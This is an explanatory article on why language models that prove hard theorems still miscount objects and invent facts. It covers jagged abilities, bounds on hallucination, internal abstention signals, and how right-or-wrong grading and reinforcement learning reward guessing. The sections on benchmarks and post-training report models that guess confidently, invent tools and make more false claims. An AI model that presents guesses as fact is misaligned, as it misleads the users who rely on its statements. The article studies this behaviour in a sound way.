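# Why AI systems score high on hard tests and still state falsehoods, and what this means for evaluation and regulation

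## What the two kinds of report say, and when they conflict

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. People use such programs to answer questions, write software and work through problems; the best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. By late 2026 these models had helped settle some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, but they still miscounted objects in pictures and stated invented facts without any sign of doubt. Anyone who buys, studies or regulates them therefore has to decide what the reports of expert work and the reports of elementary error imply together.

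Two announcements from November 2026, four days apart, are a good example. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes his statement that he found it "working with Claude". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026).

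On 24 November researchers at Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a collection of elementary questions for language models. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but the paper reports that multiple models from different companies got it wrong. Its introduction cites Alpöge's proof among other recent successes, then says that "these same models" can still fail at tasks people find routine. Whether they are the same models depends on exactly what produced each result.

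### The basic terms

Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict a body of text piece by piece. *Post-training* then shapes how it answers, using examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, or automatic checks. Automatic checks work well for mathematics because an answer is either right or wrong. Metz (2026) explains in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* that a model can work through thousands of problems and learn which methods lead to the right result.

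Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual score is *accuracy*, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Accuracy on some older benchmarks is now so high that the scores carry little information about the best models. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium report accuracy above 90% on one popular benchmark, Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, and introduce a much harder one in response, Humanity's Last Exam.

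Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from *abstentions*, in which the model declines to answer. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly has an accuracy of 60%, whether it got the other 40 wrong or replied "I don't know" to all of them. A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a precise date of birth for someone whose birthday never appeared in its training text. A confident miscount of mugs also fits this definition, although writers mostly use the term for invented facts. A *hallucination rate* measures how often a model hallucinates, but different tests divide by different totals, so the rate means little unless the reader knows the denominator.

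*Calibration* is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model attaches 90% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about ninety of them are correct. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an example of misplaced confidence, a forecast in which Claude gave the result a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". One bad forecast cannot establish poor calibration, since very unlikely events sometimes happen even when the forecaster is well calibrated. Establishing it requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

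People tend to blur capability and reliability in ordinary speech. *Capability* is what a system can do under favourable conditions. *Reliability* is how consistently it does it across repeated attempts and small changes to the task. Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" in this sense, which excludes whether a company's servers stay up. A model that counts the mugs correctly on three attempts out of four is capable of the task but not reliable at it. A proof only has to be found once, so the Riemann result is evidence of capability but doesn't show how often Claude would succeed at comparable problems.

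### When two reports contradict each other

Suppose one tester reports that a model counts objects in pictures correctly, and another reports that it does not. The reports contradict each other only if both testers examined the same system on the same task, under the same conditions, and scored it by the same measure. If any of these differs, both reports can be true.

The testers may have used different systems, either because one brand name covered different versions or because one tester connected the model to a program that enlarges parts of the picture. They may also have set different tasks. Counting three mugs on a bare table is easier than counting only the mugs without steam on a crowded café counter. Even when the system and task are the same, the conditions can differ, if one tester lets the model reason at length and the other demands an immediate reply. Differences in the measure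 are the easiest to overlook. Two testers might show the same model the same picture four times, in the same way, and each get three correct answers. The tester who counts a picture as solved when any attempt succeeds records a pass, and the tester who requires every attempt to succeed records a failure.

If all four match and the reports still disagree, either one of the testers made a mistake or two small samples differed by chance. Most of the disagreements that reach the public are between reports that differ on at least one of the four, and the proof and mugs examples differ on all of them.

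| | The Riemann hypothesis | The coffee mugs |
|---|---|---|
| System | Claude, an expert mathematician and a proof checker | A language model on its own |
| Task | Prove one theorem in a formal language | Count certain objects in a picture |
| Conditions | Months of work under expert guidance | A single question, with no tools |
| Measure | One valid proof, after any number of attempts | A correct answer on every attempt |

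The conditions matter a lot even within mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, guided work and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In an account that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge describes having two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and guided the work from there to the right analogous situation, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This account does not show that Claude would have proved the hypothesis if given only its statement and left alone. We also can't conclude that the Claude that worked with Alpöge missed the mug question, because the reported failure was by "multiple models", not necessarily all of them.

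The way cases are selected makes the two kinds of report differ even more. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure would look absurd beside the model's other achievements. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but the resulting questions can't be used to measure how often models fail at everyday questions in general. News about mathematics is also selective, because people seldom announce failed attempts on famous conjectures.

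So the two reports don't logically contradict each other, but they still seem odd together because readers assume that whoever can do a harder task can also do an easier one. This is mostly true of people. We expect a professor of number theory to be able to count mugs, for example. Whether it is true of language models is an empirical question, and the history of the subject gives reasons for doubt that are much older than the models.

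### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that AI systems could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) summarises his finding, now known as Moravec's paradox, as high-level reasoning needing relatively little computation and low-level perception a great deal. The mugs fit this pattern fairly well. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues collected, and miscounted objects alone for 23%.

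Errors of perception cannot explain every failure, because chatbots also make mistakes when there is no picture to misread. Metz describes how Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. This happened a few months after systems from Google and OpenAI correctly answered five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

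In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave the pattern a broader name, the "jagged technological frontier". They wrote that, for knowledge workers, how hard a task seems is no guide to whether AI can take it over. A year later Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined "jagged intelligence". In a post that Metz quotes, he wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which". He contrasted this with people, whose abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. His point was that the premise about harder and easier things describes human development but does not carry over to AI.

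*Jaggedness* has since acquired a more exact meaning: a profile of strengths and weaknesses that differs sharply from the usual human one. The comparison with people is part of the definition. No single person is equally good at everything either, and Morris and colleagues would call a model smooth if its peaks and valleys fell where those of a human population fall. They propose a way to put a number on the difference. For each task, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

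z = (x − μ) / σ

The result, *z*, is the model's distance from the average person, in units of how much people vary. Capping *z* at some limit, such as 3 in either direction, keeps one vastly superhuman score from outweighing the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the *z* values across all the tasks. An index of zero means the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task.

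In Morris and colleagues' worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scores 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives a jaggedness index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, for an index of 0.91. By this measure, the newer model is both stronger and more even across the tasks. However, the example uses only two tasks, and it compares the models with experts in mathematics but with people in general on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. As of January 2026, they wrote, jaggedness "is not yet measured".

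### Three readings of the record

The mildest reading of the proof and the mugs is that the reports are compatible and AI systems are better at some tasks than others. Each result is true of the task it concerns, and it surprises observers only because they expected a human pattern of abilities. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs benchmarks, comes close to this view when he tells Metz that AI has "a lot of different skills" and no general intelligence. If he is right, a system that scores high on a test should also do well on new questions of the same kind, and a weakness should remain where testers found it until developers fix it. Developers do fix weaknesses, and many of the failures that Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 no longer occur.

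A harsher reading is that the scores overstate ability. A model may have seen the test questions during training, the tester may have reported the best of several attempts, or the benchmark may measure something narrower than its name suggests. An elementary failure would then be evidence that the model's high score was misleading. The Riemann proof is hard to explain this way, because no model could have memorised a proof that did not yet exist, and plausible writing does not get an invalid proof past a Lean checker. The explanation is more convincing for scores on fixed sets of questions, where the answers have existed for years and a partial or lucky success still adds to the total.

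It may also be that nobody has described the models' abilities well enough to know in advance what they can and cannot do. The economist Joshua Gans told Metz, "There are gaps, and we don't always know where the gaps are." Successes have surprised observers too, so their errors do not come simply from being too impressed by the technology or too sceptical of it. A week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected it around 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz allows that many of them do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

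These readings can be true together. A model's abilities may be uneven whether or not testers have described them well, and its scores may be inflated on one benchmark and fair on another. But the readings lead to different predictions, so they can be tested. If scores overstate ability, they should drop when someone rewords the questions or writes new ones. If the problem is that the tasks and models are poorly described, better descriptions should let a tester predict failures before running the test. If a model's abilities are merely uneven, its scores should hold up when the questions are reworded, and it should fail in the same areas each time.

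## How training on text teaches patterns better than isolated facts

The way developers train a model should help explain where its abilities fall short. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make the piece that did come next a little more probable. The procedure is the same for every kind of text, but it teaches some things far better than others.

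A rule of grammar applies to almost every sentence, so almost every sentence in the training text helps the model learn it. Programming syntax also recurs, as does proof by induction, which takes much the same form across many theorems. Once a model has learned such a pattern, it can apply it to sentences, programs or theorems that were not in its training text. Birthdays have no such pattern. From millions of other people's birthdays, the model can learn that a date follows the words "was born on", but not which date belongs to a particular person.

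The model will therefore tend to complete the sentence with a date, even when it has no basis for choosing one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

Kalai and his three co-authors, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, then proved that pretraining produces some errors of this kind even when the training text contains no mistakes. *Nature* published a revised version of their paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

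### Generating statements and judging them

The proof links the task of generating statements to the task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones. Imagine a large pile of statements. Half come from the training text, and are therefore true, and half are falsehoods picked at random. A language model can serve as the sorter because it attaches a probability to every statement: the tester counts a statement as valid if its probability is above a fixed threshold, and as invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that sorts badly must also generate falsehoods, unless its probabilities are out of line with the training text:

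err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of erroneous ones, among all statements that sound plausible. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each set.
- err is the probability that the model generates an erroneous statement.
- err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly when the threshold is 1/|E|. The letters stand for "is it valid".
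- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total probability that those statements have in the source of the training text.

The factor of two comes from the composition of the pile. If the model rates a falsehood above the threshold, it generates that falsehood with a probability of more than 1/|E|. But the falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

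The model can also sort wrongly by rating a true statement below the threshold. Underrating a truth is not the same as stating a falsehood, but calibration links the two. If δ is zero, the model places as much total probability below the threshold as the training source does. The true statements there can receive very little of it, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| altogether, so the rest has to go to false ones.

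A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong responses and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a model sorts 15% of the pile wrongly and δ is 1%, it must generate errors at least 28% of the time.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimises cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to text that actually occurs. If δ is not zero, one can lower the loss by multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor, slightly more or less than 1, and rescaling so that the total is still 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals how steeply the loss changes as this factor moves away from 1, so training until no such easy improvement remains should bring δ close to zero. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after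 pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

This is a weak kind of calibration, different from the usual sense of the word, in which confidence matches correctness. Kalai and colleagues compare it to requiring only that a weather forecaster's average predicted chance of rain match how often it rains. A model that gave every statement the same probability would pass without having learned anything.

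The inequality allows for models that never err. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT, checks it against several such models. A model that has learned the training distribution perfectly makes no errors and sorts statements almost perfectly, so the bound implies no errors. A model that always replies "I don't know" also makes no errors, although it sorts nearly every true statement wrongly. The inequality still holds because its δ is close to 1. Real base models (models that have only been pretrained) have learned from a finite amount of text and are roughly calibrated, so neither case applies to them.

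How badly a model sorts statements depends on their subject. The lecture notes explain the contrast between grammar and birthdays with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure in learning theory. It is the largest number of examples that a family of possible rules could fit however the examples were labelled. A compact set of grammatical rules has a low dimension, so a model can learn the rules from a modest number of examples. For birthdays, the dimension grows with the number of people, because anyone could be born on any date. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) similarly argues that the number of examples a model needs to learn *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts grows at least as fast as *m* log *m*.

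### A floor set by facts seen once

A rule that Alan Turing used during the Second World War can help estimate how much a training text leaves out, even though nobody can list everything that is missing. Under this rule, the chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of observations so far that are of things seen exactly once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a new species.

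Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts with no pattern behind them. They define the *singleton rate*, sr, as the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. For birthdays, their theorem then says that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of someone's birthday. Twenty million are about people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary, and the other 80 million repeat the birthdays of better-known people. The singleton rate is then 20%. The second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model must give a false birthday at least 18% of the time.

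Kalai and colleagues round this to a simpler rule: if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The rounding is reasonable only for very large collections. With a million birthday statements, the third term would be nearly 12 points and the floor would fall below 8%. They also prove that some calibrated algorithm would have an error rate of at most 20.1% in the larger example, so the floor is close to the lowest error rate calibrated training can achieve.

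The 20% of birthdays that appear once indicate how much is missing from the training text. The errors that the theorem guarantees come mainly from people whose birthdays never appeared there. A model could memorise every birthday that appears once and still be subject to the floor. The rate also depends on users asking about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors than the floor implies, while questions about Einstein should produce hardly any.

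When every fact in a category appears many times, the singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no minimum hallucination rate. Training text names national capitals many times, and models rarely get them wrong. An experimental study by Miao and Kearns, which the Nature article cites, largely supports the predicted relationship between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

### Where the theorems stop

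Both theorems count "I don't know" as a valid response and let the training text contain it. But a calibrated base model abstains in this way about as often as its training text does, and not necessarily when it lacks the answer. Developers can teach the model to abstain more in post-training. This raises δ, and a δ of 20 points would remove the floor in the birthday example. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and that any language model that never errs must be poorly calibrated in their sense. In the everyday sense of calibration, a model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer would be better calibrated than one that guesses.

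The singleton theorem is about algorithms that have only their training examples to go on, whereas a model with search can also open the obituary. The general inequality still applies to such a model, as the 2025 paper points out, but good search results should help it tell valid statements from invalid ones and so lower the bound. Search won't help with facts that nobody has published, such as some people's birthdays.

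The singleton theorem also doesn't cover errors in following rules. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1, and anyone who can spell can work it out. The model finds this difficult because it receives the word in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Since the two models probably learned from similar text, Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to DeepSeek-V3's poor fit to the task rather than to a missing fact.

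The general inequality covers errors like this, because a model that fits a task badly will also sort statements about it badly. The clearest case is an old type of program that predicted each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He" both end in "out of", so the program could not distinguish them and had to be wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Poor fit may also explain why models have invented so many book and article references, even though Kalai and colleagues would expect real references to appear repeatedly in training text.

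They also name unfamiliar questions as a source of error. A model may answer wrongly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because few texts put the question that way. The chatbots that advised walking to the repair shop and leaving the car behind may have made the same type of mistake. Neither that advice nor the miscounted mugs involved a fact that appeared too rarely in the training text.

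### Signals of knowing and not knowing

The theorems treat a model as a set of probabilities, regardless of how it produces them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have looked for internal signals that distinguish questions a model can answer from those it can't.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one such signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found a circuit, active by default, that leads the model to reply that it has too little information to answer. When a question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for "known entities" suppresses this circuit and the model answers. When the question was about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, the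 circuit stayed active and the model declined.

The researchers then switched on the "known answer" features artificially, and the model replied that Michael Batkin plays chess. They write that this worked "quite consistently" but give no rate. The same misfire can happen without intervention when the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. That would account for some invented birthdays, because a familiar name can switch off the default without supplying a date. However, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and at the time, understanding the circuits behind even a short prompt took a few hours of human work.

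A related experiment suggests that the signal exists before developers teach a model to decline. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) used a tool trained on a base model to find directions in its internal activity that indicate whether it recognises an athlete, a film or another entity. The same directions worked in the chat version. By adjusting them, the researchers could make the chat model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent details about unfamiliar ones. They infer that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

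*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why models still answer questions they should decline, even if they have such signals. The study covered ten models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It used three sets of questions, some answerable and some not. The unanswerable ones either had no definite answer or came with documents that lacked the necessary information.

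Just before a model produces its first word, it has a score for every word it could begin with. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin an abstention. If the resulting margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In random pairs with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

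The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network to find which components affected the margin. In every model, a small share of them (median 5.2%) accounted for most of the effect. The components that promote abstaining tend to come later in the network than those that promote answering, and they often act too late or too weakly to reverse the lean toward answering.

Nguyen and colleagues checked these roles by amplifying each group of components up to threefold:

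| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those promoting answers | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Those promoting abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each change reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. The answer-promoting components had the stronger effect. Amplifying them tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions, while amplifying the abstention-promoting components a thousandfold still left some unsupported answers.

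Removing components had a less clear-cut effect. Without the abstention-promoting group, 17.1% of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and 7.8% switched the other way. Without the answer-promoting group, 31.7% switched to answering and 3.4% switched to abstaining, although one would expect this removal to make models more cautious. It also made the margin much worse at separating the two kinds of question, so these components seem to do more than push models towards answering.

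The circuit contained more information than the models used. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide from the circuit's activity whether to answer. Its decisions were correct 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than those based on the margin alone, and it cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. It also beat the margin on two sets of questions it had not trained on. However, the study covers only questions that nobody could answer from the information given. It does not cover facts that exist but that the model never learned, such as a person's birthday. The work on known and unknown names is closer to that case.

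### Is hallucination built into the transformer?

Nearly all of today's language models are *transformers*, networks that predict each piece of text by weighing its relations to the earlier ones. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that this design makes hallucination unavoidable. They are replying to Kalai and colleagues' other main claim, that hallucinations persist because tests reward guessing. They think changing the rewards would treat only the symptom.

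Their argument starts from the fact that a transformer must always produce a continuation. Its probabilities reflect how often similar text occurred, not whether that text is true. Where the training text is sparse, the model receives only a weak signal and produces something plausible. They write that "I do not know" has "no internal correlate" for a transformer. A model may learn to produce the phrase, but only as another word pattern that certain contexts trigger.

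The first step is correct but proves little, because "I don't know" is itself a continuation. A model that produces those words when it lacks an answer has, for the user's purposes, abstained. The claim about internal correlates is more important, and the interpretability findings are evidence against it. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that differ between known and unknown names, and altering those features changes whether it answers. The ten models that Nguyen and colleagues examined are also transformers, and they leaned towards abstaining on 73% of the unanswerable questions.

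Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that these signals track familiarity and not knowledge, and the misfires on half-familiar names fit that description. The signals can still be useful if a model is more often right about familiar names, because it will then make fewer errors by abstaining on unfamiliar ones.

Training and instructions also affect how often models guess. Kalai and colleagues report that on a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while the company's later GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. In another experiment, they told four leading models from different companies that abstaining would earn partial credit, and all four abstained more, according to the lecture notes. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that incentives may make models guess less often, but deny that incentives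 can eliminate hallucination.

In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, to say "I don't know" in place of its wrong answers about rivers in the United States. Only 56.7% of the model's abstentions were appropriate, and it abstained in 63.7% of the cases where it should have. Its accuracy also fell, from 16.7% to 8.6%.

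They then tried an external checker, the "licensing oracle", with a different setup. The checker breaks each claim into a subject, a relation and an object, looks it up in a structured database, and replaces it with an abstention if the database does not support it. With the checker, no false answers got through and accuracy was 89.1%.

The fine-tuning result is weak evidence about transformers in general because it comes from a single run on one small model. That Gemma model also had the worst record of the ten in Nguyen and colleagues' study, where it answered 41% of the unanswerable questions. The checker's perfect record is partly a matter of definition, because the checker blocks whatever the database doesn't support, and the researchers used the same database to decide which answers it should have blocked. A language model supplied about 15% of the database's attributes, so it may have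 invented some of the facts used for checking. The evaluation also assumed that the system extracted every claim correctly.

Another argument that hallucination is inevitable applies to models of any architecture, not only transformers. Mohsin and colleagues list every computable model and every possible question, then define a "true" answer to the first question that differs from the first model's answer, a true answer to the second that differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about something. But the proof counts any response other than the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", so it shows that no model can answer everything correctly, not that every model must state falsehoods.

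Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the stronger conclusion. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which responds "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates as long as the database is right. It is much more like Ackermann and Emanuilov's checker than like a chatbot, and both avoid falsehoods by refusing everything outside a fixed store of facts.

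## How grading and later training reward guessing

Post-training can make a model abstain more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to take this far because the tests they use to compare models give no credit for abstaining.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so any guess with some chance of being right raises its expected score. A model that guesses 10 September for strangers' birthdays will be right about once in 365 times, so on average it scores higher than a model that always says it doesn't know.

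Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60%. The second guesses at random on those 40, gets about ten right and scores about 70%, so it ranks higher on accuracy even though it gives about 30 false answers.

Deducting points for wrong answers can reverse the ranking. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then answering earns on average

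p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold *t* can set L/(1 + L) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty L | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
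|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

The 2025 version of the paper misprints the middle penalty as 2. With a penalty of 1, the guesser in the example drops to 40 points and the cautious model stays at 60. Scoring that discourages guessing is much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues note that several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT either penalised wrong answers or gave partial credit for blanks.

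### What the leading benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks prominent in mid-2025 to see how common right-or-wrong grading is. They took eight from two popular leaderboards and added Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", but 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

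Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. One of the two leaderboards belongs to a collection of hundreds of tests, some of which count "I don't know" as the right answer. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy. But calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

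The full results for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, show how much an accuracy score can hide. Kalai and colleagues tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4. Even GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, would have scored slightly higher by abstaining on every question, which would have earned zero.

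For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran both models again and got somewhat different figures. With no instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly. When they told it that only correct answers would count and that it should guess if unsure, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. Its accuracy was then slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions. GPT-5-mini had attempted about 62 more questions in every hundred and gained about six correct answers.

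### How training on checkable problems can add errors

Benchmarks compare finished models, but developers often use the same kind of scoring in *reinforcement learning*, a form of post-training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For a mathematics problem, the model makes several attempts, a program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. One common algorithm, described in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), subtracts the average reward for the group of attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

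Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two correct attempts get a value of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so the algorithm discourages the abstention as much as the wrong answers. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward and the algorithm doesn't favor any of them. Abstaining is therefore never rewarded more than a wrong answer, even on problems the model cannot solve.

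This training can make a model much better at mathematics. It may also make the model more likely to answer questions on other subjects, where nothing checks its answers before the user sees them. By attempting more questions, the model would then produce more true statements and more false ones.

OpenAI's reasoning models seemed to follow this pattern in April 2025. The company's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report that accompanied their release (OpenAI, 2025), compares them with the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts:

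| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

OpenAI wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, and that it needed more research to understand the cause. If both rows are shares of all questions, which the card does not make explicit, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of them and o3 to only 8%. The company attributed o4-mini's poor result partly to its size, since smaller models know less about the world. The change from o1 to o3 was smaller on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose from 47% to 49% and hallucination from 44% to 51%. Comparing finished products can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they may differ in many other ways.

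Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, ran a more controlled experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They studied *tools*, outside programs such as a clock or a weather service that a model can call on for help. They prepared requests that each needed one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model should have replied that it could not do the task. Yin and colleagues counted how often it invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one instead, before and after training it to use tools:

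| Training | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

As the model became more skilled, it also made things up more often. Both failure rates also rose when the researchers trained it only on school mathematics problems, which involved no tools, so the increase was not just the result of a habit of calling tools. The model's general ability to follow instructions declined only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 on a standard test.

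Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters more than reinforcement learning itself. Their comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because the model trained without written reasoning also improved much less at its task. Qwen3-8B, a newer model whose reasoning mode users can switch on and off, provides better evidence. Turning on reasoning raised its failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when it had an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% when it had no tool. The 5.4% is far below the older model's 34.8%, so a model can reason at length without often inventing tools.

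*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites a broader test, AbstentionBench, which covers 20 datasets. In that test, too, training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by an average of 24% across only two pairs of models.

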